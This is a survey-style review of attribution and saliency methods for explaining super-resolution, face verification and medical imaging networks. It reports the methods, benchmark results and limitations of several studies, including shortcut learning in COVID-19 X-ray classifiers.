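A super-resolution network enlarges an image and fills in detail. *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (Gu and Dong, 2020) explains the presence of detail rather than the brightness of output pixels, because a pixel's brightness depends mostly on the input pixel at the same place and explaining it would reveal little. The target function $D$ adds up the brightness gradients within a small patch of the output to measure how much edge and texture the patch contains.

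They then use integrated gradients with a different baseline. A black image would be a poor choice because, on the straight path from black to the original, even a very dark image has all its edges. Gu and Dong start from a blurred copy and gradually reduce the blur:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = \omega(\sigma - \alpha\sigma) \otimes x, \qquad \phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial D\big(F(\gamma(\alpha))\big)}{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}\, \frac{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

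Here $F$ is the network, $\omega$ is a Gaussian blur of the given width, and $\otimes$ stands for convolution. At $\alpha = 0$ the image has the full blur $\sigma$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. The scores add up to the difference in detail between the two outputs. A pixel in the middle of a flat area does not change along the path and so scores zero, even if the network uses the flatness. (The step-by-step version printed in the paper subtracts in the wrong order, which reverses every sign. The published maps show absolute values, so they look the same.)

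To summarise how much of the input a network uses, Gu and Dong compute the Gini coefficient $G$ of the absolute scores, a measure that economists use for income inequality. The diffusion index is

$$\mathrm{DI} = (1 - G) \times 100$$

The index measures how evenly the scores are spread across the pixels, not how far the pixels lie from the patch. For four pixels, scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) give an index of 100, scores of (2, 2, 0, 0) give 50 and scores of (4, 0, 0, 0) give 25.

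Gu and Dong calculated it for 48 networks on 150 difficult images. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses closeness to the true image in decibels (dB).

| Network | Receptive field | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 3.0 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| RNAN | Whole image | 13.2 | 21.91 |
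| SAN | Whole image | 18.6 | 22.55 |

Even the highest index is far below 100, so a few pixels account for most of the attribution. RNAN has access to more pixels than RRDBNet but had about the same index, so access to more pixels did not guarantee their use. Across the 48 networks, the logarithm of the index and the PSNR had a correlation above 0.8. Gu and Dong conclude that using more pixels leads to better results. But 30 of the networks were larger and smaller versions of two designs, and size could raise both the index and the PSNR. EDSR and RRDBNet also had the same PSNR despite very different indices.

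### Replacing patches to test their effect

A local attribution map also does not show whether a pixel improved the result. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, test this by replacing 8 × 8 patches of the input, one at a time, with patches from other photographs. Each replacement has the same kind of degradation as the original, such as noise of the same strength, because a black square would be unlike anything the network had learned to restore. The effect of patch $p$ is

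$$\phi_p = \mathrm{PSNR}(x) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{PSNR}(x_{p \leftarrow t})$$

where the PSNR covers only the chosen region of the output, and $x_{p \leftarrow t}$ is the image with replacement $t$ in place of patch $p$. A positive value means that the original patch helped. A negative one means that the region came out better, on average, with a random patch in its place.

An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 1,024 patches, so testing 500 replacements for each would require 512,000 runs. Hu and colleagues first try three replacements per patch and continue only with patches that have a noticeable effect. This takes about 5% of the runs and gives maps that are roughly 83% similar to the full ones.

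The table shows the average percentages of helpful and harmful patches for three network designs, each trained separately for three tasks.

| Network | Super-resolution | Noise removal | Rain removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAN | 31.1 / 21.4 | 4.8 / 0.6 | 3.6 / 9.1 |
| SwinIR | 22.9 / 18.8 | 4.9 / 1.8 | 8.9 / 2.7 |
| SRResNet | 7.0 / 3.0 | 3.7 / 0.3 | 1.4 / 3.8 |

Super-resolution networks that draw on more of the image also use many patches that make the result worse. Helpful and harmful pixels raise the diffusion index equally, so a higher index alone cannot support the claim in *HIMOSA* (2025) that its super-resolution network focuses on meaningful context. For noise removal, most patches outside the region had no effect, even in networks designed to use the whole image.

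Hu and colleagues traced the harmful effects in RCAN to layers that average each feature map over the entire image. When they replaced these with averages over smaller areas, the worst effect of a single patch became much weaker in their example. In another experiment, they adjusted a single pixel in the most harmful patch and improved the region by 5.13 dB. This is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because they tuned the pixel over 2,000 steps to match the true image, much as an adversarial attack would. The result shows how sensitive RCAN is to one pixel, but it doesn't show that the original pixel caused the harm.

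Replacing one patch at a time can also underestimate the influence of repeated patterns. If a façade has twenty identical windows and the network uses them all to restore another one, replacing any single window may change almost nothing. A local attribution map could still highlight all twenty, so the network may use a patch even if replacing it has no measured effect.

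## Face recognition: explaining why two images match

Software first finds the face in an image, crops it and aligns it. A face recognition network then turns the cropped image into an embedding, which has 128 numbers in FaceNet and 512 in ArcFace, two widely used networks. To check whether two images $x$ and $x'$ show the same person, the system computes the cosine similarity $s(x, x')$ of their embeddings and accepts the pair if the similarity reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, the system accepts fewer pairs of different people (false matches) but rejects more pairs of the same person (false rejections).

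A face verification result depends on both photographs. One photograph may match a second because of the eyes and a third because of the mouth, so no single map can show "what the network recognised" in it. RELAX and COCOA also explain cosine similarities, but they map only the image being explained, whereas face verification needs a map of each photograph.

### Masking one image at a time

Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to pairs of faces. Their method, S-RISE, covers the first image with a random mask $m^n$ made of small Gaussian spots and compares the result with the unmasked second image. It repeats this with 1,000 masks and adds them up, weighted by similarity:

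$$H_i = \sum_n s(m^n \odot x,\, x')\, m^n_i$$

Swapping the two images gives the map for the second one. In an earlier definition, the task was to use three images to find the regions that make a photograph resemble the right person and not a particular other person. Lu and Ebrahimi object that a real system decides about each pair separately, so they explain each pair separately.

The paper tests S-RISE on 50 sets of photographs from LFW, a standard collection of faces, by removing the highest-ranked pixels until the system changes its decision. This took 21% of the pixels with 1,000 masks and 45% with 10. The paper does not compare S-RISE with other methods.

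S-RISE has trouble showing where two faces differ. Suppose the person in the first image wears a hat and the person in the second does not:

| Visible in the first image | Similarity to the second image |
|---|---|
| Eyes and hat | 0.6 |
| Eyes only | 0.8 |
| Hat only | 0.0 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Showing the hat always lowers the similarity by 0.2, but S-RISE gives it a positive score of 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the eyes. A region with no effect would score 0.8, half of the total, but the map does not show this neutral level.

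*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) solves this with CorrRISE, a method that correlates the mask's value at each pixel with the similarity. In the example, the correlation is 0.95 for the eyes and −0.32 for the hat, and it would be zero for a region with no effect. Positive values form a map of similar regions, and negative values form a map of dissimilar ones. CorrRISE uses 500 masks. It covers only one image at a time, because the network might otherwise match two faces simply for having the same mask.

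A correlation does not show how large an effect is. If the four similarities in the table were 0.36, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.32, the effects would be ten times smaller but the map would be identical. It therefore helps to show the similarity and the threshold next to the map.

In two cases where the network wrongly matched images of different people, CorrRISE marked the nose and mouth as similar and found no clearly dissimilar region. The table shows how verification accuracy changed on average as the researchers removed or restored the highest-ranked pixels. CPLFW contains faces in very different poses, and MinPlus is an earlier masking method.

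| Method | LFW, removal (lower is better) | LFW, restoration (higher is better) | CPLFW, removal | CPLFW, restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 46.4 | 68.0 | 37.1 | 58.3 |
| RISE | 34.4 | 81.8 | 30.9 | 67.7 |
| MinPlus | 30.0 | 85.2 | 21.3 | 75.2 |
| CorrRISE | 23.3 | 85.7 | 17.6 | 77.9 |

CorrRISE was clearly best at removal and slightly ahead of MinPlus at restoration. However, the test used only matching pairs, because some of the other methods cannot handle non-matching ones, so it did not cover CorrRISE's main addition, the maps of dissimilar regions. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) tests those maps separately. It also extends the method to identification, where a system ranks a gallery of faces by their similarity to a new one.

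### Scoring pairs of pixels

Two separate maps can show that the eyes mattered in both photographs, but not that the network compared the eyes with each other. An example with two pixels makes the difference clear. The first network uses the pixels themselves as its embedding, $(x_1, x_2)$. The second has a single number, $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Taking the dot product of the embeddings as the similarity, the two networks compute

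$$x_1 x'_1 + x_2 x'_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 x'_1 + x_1 x'_2 + x_2 x'_1 + x_2 x'_2\big)$$

If both images are (1, 1), both networks give a similarity of 2. Each term belongs to one pixel of the first image (row) and one of the second (column), so the terms form a table of pair scores:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

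Summing each row gives the first image's map, and summing each column gives the second's. All four maps are (1, 1), so separate maps cannot distinguish the networks. The pair scores show that the first network compares pixels in the same place, while the second compares total brightness. This difference affects other images, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

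BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced, computes such pair scores for deep networks. It applies relevance propagation to each number $m$ of the embedding, once per image. If pixel $i$ of the first image receives relevance $R_{im}$ and pixel $i'$ of the second receives $R'_{i'm}$, their pair score is

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}\, R'_{i'm}$$

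In the second network above, every pixel has relevance $1/\sqrt{2}$, which gives the pair scores of ½. The method is called second-order because it scores products of two inputs. For networks of ReLU layers without constant offsets, the pair scores add up to the dot product.

Explaining an embedding of 512 numbers requires 1,024 propagations. Two images of 128 × 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of pixels, far too many to display. Eberle and colleagues therefore projected the embedding onto 100 random directions and combined the pixels into blocks of 8 × 8, which leaves 65,536 pairs of blocks.

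One test of BiLRP used a network trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, so the correct explanation was known. BiLRP recovered the matching digits better than three simpler methods. One of these, the squared product of the two inputs, could not separate matches from non-matches because it does not depend on the network.

Eberle and colleagues then compared photographs of faces using VGG-16, which had learned to classify objects. The similarity came mostly from the eyes or nose in the last feature layer, and from more of the face in a middle layer. They suspected that the last layer had lost too many features to tell people apart, and trained simple classifiers on both layers to check. Accuracy was higher with the middle layer, at 0.92 versus 0.75 on LFW and 0.62 versus 0.19 on another collection of faces. The explanations had led to a correct prediction, although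 they came from only one pair of images per dataset.

The result may not apply to networks trained on faces, because those features are useful for their task. Face networks also use cosine similarity rather than the dot product. Dividing every pair score by the product of the two embeddings' lengths makes the scores add up to the cosine similarity, but this treats the lengths as constants and ignores how pixels affect them.

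### Regions that identify a person

Someone who wants to hide a person's identity in many photographs needs to know which regions matter in all of them, not just in one pair. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) looked for such regions in images of 1,000 people, using nine networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, maps of the critical regions overlapped by 0.32 to 0.57 for the same person and by 0.04 to 0.13 for different people. The nose made up 19% to 30% of these regions.

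Consistent maps do not prove that the regions they highlight matter, since photographs of the same person look alike in many ways. In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues therefore tested whether covering those regions prevents recognition. They computed maps for all pairs of a person's photographs, averaged them, and covered the top 1% of pixels in every photograph of that person. They tested five methods on seven convolutional networks, two of them trained on synthetic faces. The methods were S-RISE, CorrRISE, Grad-CAM and two Grad-CAM variants that weight each position separately: Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, on which the 2025 study had based its maps.

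The table gives the average recognition accuracy with black masks, so a lower number means that the method found pixels that matter more for recognition. Without masks, the average on LFW was about 0.97.

| Method | LFW | Different ages | Different poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.622 | 0.485 | 0.375 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.851 | 0.748 | 0.661 |
| S-RISE | 0.945 | 0.853 | 0.797 |
| CorrRISE | 0.954 | 0.859 | 0.817 |
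| LayerCAM | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.812 |

This nearly reverses the ranking by Lu and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM++ did much worse than CorrRISE. The two tests measure different things, because a region that explains one pair well may not matter in the person's other photographs. But the comparison by Borsukiewicz and colleagues also favoured the Grad-CAM family, because they chose the layer and loss function that reduced accuracy most for these methods and used the published settings for S-RISE and CorrRISE. The choice of layer alone changed the LFW result for Grad-CAM++ from 0.826 to 0.639.

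The size of the mask made surprisingly little difference for Grad-CAM++. On a FaceNet network with an unmasked accuracy of 0.965, covering 1% of the pixels lowered accuracy to 0.549, and covering 5% lowered it to 0.540. With S-RISE, the corresponding accuracies were 0.903 and 0.672. Grad-CAM++ may rank a few decisive pixels first. The result could also be an artefact. If ReLU sets a person's entire map to zero, all pixels tie for the top 1%, and the software might cover the whole face. Counting the covered pixels would settle this.

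The same uncertainty affects the results on transfer between networks. Grad-CAM++ masks from this FaceNet network reduced accuracy on the photographs with different poses to between 0.04 and 0.15 on all seven networks. Masks from the two networks trained on synthetic faces left accuracy between 0.76 and 0.94. The effect thus depended mainly on which network produced the mask and hardly on which network was tested. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the regions critical to identity transfer well between networks, but masks that cover most of a face would transfer just as well. The main text reports no control with randomly placed masks of the same size.

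### Networks with built-in explanations

Some researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to explain. In 2019, Yin and colleagues added a loss that encourages a face network's filters to respond to different parts of the face. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes this as a way to learn more structured activations. In 2021, a module called xCos split the similarity between two images into local similarities between corresponding regions, each with a learned weight, so the explanation map is part of the calculation.

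Lu and colleagues point out that these designs require special training and so cannot explain a system that is already in use. A built-in map can also indicate the wrong locations. Zhang and Günther found that cells in the top row of a deep face network can draw on the centre of the face, so a comparison of two "forehead" cells may actually be based on the nose.

Language models that accept images can also explain a match in words. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) found that giving such models additional information alongside the photographs made their decisions more accurate but did not consistently make their explanations faithful.

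### Which property of the region counted

A map that highlights the eyes does not show whether the network used their shape, the skin around them or a pair of glasses. *Shape vs. Texture* (Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues, 2026) separated shape from texture and found that recognition by texture relied more on the area around the eyes, while recognition by shape drew more evenly on the whole face. A location map of the original photograph would combine these two patterns.

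Another approach is to train a probe, a classifier that learns to predict an attribute, such as age or sex, from the embedding alone. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tested 113 attributes on FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. They counted an attribute as predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all test images or on the half about which the probe was most confident, and 74 attributes met this standard. The table shows some results for CelebA on all test images, where guessing would give 50%.

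| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |

Hats and glasses were easier to predict than nose shape, although a face network should ignore accessories and could use the nose to recognise someone. Some of the difference may come from the labels, because annotators agree more easily on a hat than on a big nose. Attributes also occur together. Few men in CelebA wear lipstick, so a probe for lipstick could succeed largely by detecting sex.

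Terhörst and colleagues caution that a failed probe does not prove that an attribute is absent, and later results support this. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) predicted gender from ArcFace embeddings with 65.1% balanced accuracy using a linear probe and 95.8% using a neural network. After they erased everything a linear probe could use, the neural network still reached 96.0%. A concept vector is also a single linear direction, so a concept map for gender could miss most of this information.

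A probe can succeed even if the attribute does not affect the match. Testing whether it does requires changing the attribute and measuring the similarity again. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) edits concepts in face embeddings, which could make such tests possible without altering the photograph.

TEMPER removes an attribute instead. It maps the embedding to fewer numbers and trains this mapping to make the attribute unpredictable while keeping images of the same person similar. When gender was nearly unpredictable (at most 52.5% accuracy), the system still accepted 82.4% of true matches, down from 97.6%, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people. Most of the identifying information therefore survives, but the drop in accepted matches does not measure how much the network relied on gender, because shortening the embedding also discards other information.

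Attribution maps also cannot show whether a system is equally accurate for different groups. Öztürk and colleagues found that, with the original embeddings and one threshold for everyone, the false match rate was about 1.8 times as high for women as for men. Among the four ethnic groups in their data, it was about five times as high for the group labelled Asian as for the one labelled Caucasian. A milder version of TEMPER nearly equalised the false match rates for women and men, but false rejections rose from 2.3% overall to 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men.

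Lu and colleagues state that CorrRISE shows no significant bias across demographic groups, based on maps of selected faces. Those maps provide little evidence about the recognition system's error rates. At a false match rate of around 0.1%, a thousand pairs of different people produce about one false match, so detecting a difference between groups takes many thousands of pairs.

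## Medical imaging networks

A radiologist can outline a collapsed lung on an X-ray, whereas it is hard to say in advance which part of a face should identify a person. Researchers can therefore compare an attribution map of a medical image with an expert's outline, which is one reason medicine became the main testing ground for these methods. Errors in medicine also have serious consequences, and a network can assign as much confidence to its wrong predictions as to its correct ones. Experts need a long time to draw outlines, so most training images are labelled only with the diseases present. Many developers use attribution maps to locate the disease without outlines, and several large vendors of chest X-ray software show clinicians where a suspected disease is.

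### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known reference for comparing saliency maps with radiologists' annotations. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on X-rays from a test set of 500 patients. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two serves as the human standard.

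The benchmark covers Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and occlusion, applied to convolutional classifiers. Saporta and colleagues used an automatic threshold to turn each saliency map into an outline, then measured its overlap (IoU) with the reference outline. They also measured the hit rate, the share of findings for which the map's highest-scoring pixel lay inside the reference outline. The two measures can disagree, as in one X-ray with fluid around the lung, where the overlap was only 0.078 but the highest-scoring pixel was a hit.

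Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best, but its overlap was on average about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76% lower and the hit rate 66% lower. Small findings and findings with complex shapes were generally difficult, which Saporta and colleagues attribute to the coarse 14 × 14 grid. The network recognised support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well (AUROC 0.969), but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 36%. Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did for two findings, partial lung collapse and consolidation. The radiologists' average overlap did not exceed 0.72 for any finding, so the reference outlines are themselves uncertain.

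The gap remains with a newer type of network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same outlines to test a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The transformer's low rate may be partly due to Grad-CAM itself, which agreed poorly with two other attribution methods on that network. They did not test methods designed for transformers.

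### Repeatability and sensitivity to the weights

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied eight saliency methods to classifiers for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pneumonia. They first measured localisation using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is essentially average precision, and then added tests that do not depend on a radiologist's outline.

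| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all outlines in the training and validation data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The map in the third row is the same for every patient and uses no information from the classifier. For pneumonia, it still beat every method except XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image rather than single pixels. A map can therefore score fairly well just by highlighting places where the disease is common.

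To test sensitivity to the weights, Arun and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. They compared the new saliency maps with the originals using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. A method passed if its maps from the fully random network resembled the originals less than the maps of two different patients resembled each other. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. XRAI had located the diseases best but failed on both, possibly because it takes the shapes of its regions from the image, so they stay the same whatever the classifier has learned.

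The repeatability test compared maps from two separately trained classifiers with the same design. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with a similarity of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the least repeatable (0.176 and 0.270). When the second classifier had a different design, XRAI's similarity fell to 0.487 and 0.754. Two networks trained to locate the disease had similarities of 0.976 and 0.802.

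Low repeatability is a practical problem if the maps change when a hospital updates its software. But it does not prove that a method is unfaithful, because two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. High repeatability does not prove faithfulness either, since the average outline would be perfectly repeatable. XRAI's stability may have the same cause as its failure in the weight test. The localisation networks also had an advantage because they were trained to produce the same outlines.

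Both classifiers in Chapagai and colleagues' study passed a similar weight-randomisation test. Randomising the final layer reduced the correlation between the original and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. The test is easy for the DenseNet to pass, because Grad-CAM uses the final layer's weights directly to combine the feature maps.

### How COVID-19 classifiers used shortcuts

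Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network in the same way to find out what it learned. The positive examples came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative examples from a collection of about 112,000 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

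The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly on the other collection. The drop persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which suggests that it did not occur simply because the Spanish patients had fewer visible signs of disease.

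They then computed attribution maps with expected gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to look for COVID-19.

To find out what differed in the highlighted regions, DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that make a negative X-ray look like a positive one and vice versa. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The generators learn how the two collections differ without using the classifier, so their images show which shortcuts are available but not whether the classifier uses them. The classifier reversed its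 predictions on the generated images, but these differed from the originals in several ways at once, so the reversal doesn't show which change was responsible.

More direct evidence came from changing one feature at a time. When the researchers exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image (about a million-fold increase in the odds) and fell by 5.63 for the positive one (a decrease by a factor of about 280). As a control, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that only four patches raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

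These figures come from individual images, so they show that the classifier can respond strongly to a marker but not how often a marker decides the diagnosis. Still, the methods complemented each other. The maps suggested where to look, the generated images suggested what differed there, and the edits tested whether the classifier responded.

Some shortcuts also work at a new hospital, so testing a classifier there may not reveal them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test.

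Other shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely used collection, differ in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have these shortcuts. An attribution map could highlight the lungs even if the classifier responded only to their sharpness.

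### Plausibility and faithfulness

A map is plausible if it matches what an expert would expect, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline measures plausibility. If the map misses the lesion, the method may be at fault, or the network may have used something other than the lesion. A faithful map of the COVID-19 classifier should sometimes miss the lungs, because the classifier sometimes relied on regions outside them. A method that always highlighted the lungs would have hidden this reliance. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot distinguish a poor network from a poor method.

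Separating them requires evidence about the network from a source other than the map. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, obtained such evidence for models that answer questions about X-rays, including MedGemma-4B. They covered each of an image's 256 patches in turn and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. For the base version of MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes in one collection contained 14.8% of this effect but only 8.7% of the attention. The model relied on the marked regions more than its attention map suggested, so the map was at least partly at fault.

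Across the whole image, attention correlated at −0.10 with the effect of covering a patch. The correlation was +0.06 in a second collection, so attention was a poor guide to which patches mattered in both. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost no use of the image for its map to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found that Grad-CAM on two chest X-ray classifiers located disease better than chance, and they conclude that attention maps fail where ordinary classifiers succeed. This overstates the difference, because Grad-CAM on their DenseNet placed 20.9% of its total score inside the radiologists' outlines, while attention in one fine-tuned version of MedGemma placed 21.4% there.

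A map can also be plausible when the prediction is wrong. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a mammogram with a cancer to which the network gave a probability of only 0.087, even though the map overlapped with the cancer. These results can be consistent, because a map shows where the evidence is strongest within the image, and the strongest evidence may still be weak.

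Masking tests measure faithfulness more directly, but their results depend on how researchers remove the pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as healthy, benign or malignant. They removed patches from the scans, starting with those each method ranked highest, and recorded the network's confidence. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

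| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Patches excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Masking patches in black made the methods seem hardly better than chance. The black value was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans, so any black patch could disturb the network regardless of what it covered. Excluding patches from the attention calculation avoids this, and the same maps then did much better than a random order. For a malignant case, all the methods that explain a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion, although their masking scores differed considerably.

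Grad-CAM's score also depended on the target function, worsening from 0.336 to 0.475 when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three diagnoses. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, which limits how far the ranking of methods applies to better networks. These errors don't invalidate the test, because a faithful map should also explain a mistaken prediction.

Another option is to build a classifier whose calculation shows where the evidence came from. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is part of the prediction. Its average AUROC on ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network, but its sensitivity across all 14 findings was lower, at 76.3% against 79.8%. Like multipath attribution, this approach requires a new classifier.

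### Using maps to spot wrong predictions

Clinicians may want a map mainly to warn them of unreliable predictions. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* reports that researchers advised radiologists to be cautious about a prediction if the map extended beyond the tumour's edges. Checking maps only for correct predictions cannot justify such a rule. In *PulmoX-Net*, for instance, clinicians rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but all 100 maps came from correct predictions, and maps of wrong predictions might have looked just as plausible.

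Chapagai and colleagues tested a related rule on 303,768 decisions per network, using X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1. The researchers then tested how well $E$ separated correct alarms from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the DenseNet, $E$ scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The classifier's confidence, measured as the distance from its decision threshold, scored 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

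Adding $E$ to a warning system based on confidence did not help, and in Hanoi it made the system worse. At a given level of confidence, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital, so the system learned to treat such maps as a sign of error, but in Hanoi these predictions were more often right. The relationship was weak within single diseases, so the researchers suspect that much of the reversal came from differences in which diseases the network flagged at each hospital.

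A false alarm usually arises because something in the chest resembles the disease, so we would expect its map to highlight the chest too. The result is limited because $E$ can detect a map that highlights a marker in the corner, but not one that highlights the wrong part of the lung. A radiologist who looks at the map together with the X-ray might notice more.

### Whether maps help clinicians

To test whether maps help clinicians, a study must compare clinicians who see the AI's prediction and a map with clinicians who see only the prediction. Some studies lack the second group. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 images. But each radiologist had already read every image without a map, and the study describes no reading with the prediction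 alone. The improvement could therefore come from familiarity with the images or from the prediction itself.

Two studies with a suitable comparison, between predictions with and without attribution maps, came to different results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with maps than with predictions alone, and they were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Arun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding maps to the prediction did not further improve clinicians' performance.

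Maps may not protect clinicians from a systematically biased network. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop is the effect of the biased AI and its explanations together, not the additional effect of the explanations.

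Two smaller studies report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw an X-ray, then a heat map, and then the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was correct, accuracy improved significantly between the first and last stages (p = 0.007), so the improvement may have come from the diagnosis and not the map. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians used photographs of faces to identify genetic syndromes. Their confidence rose by 0.41 after correct predictions with maps and by 0.30 without them. After wrong predictions, it fell by 0.15 with maps and by 0.06 without. Both differences favour maps, but the standard errors are large.

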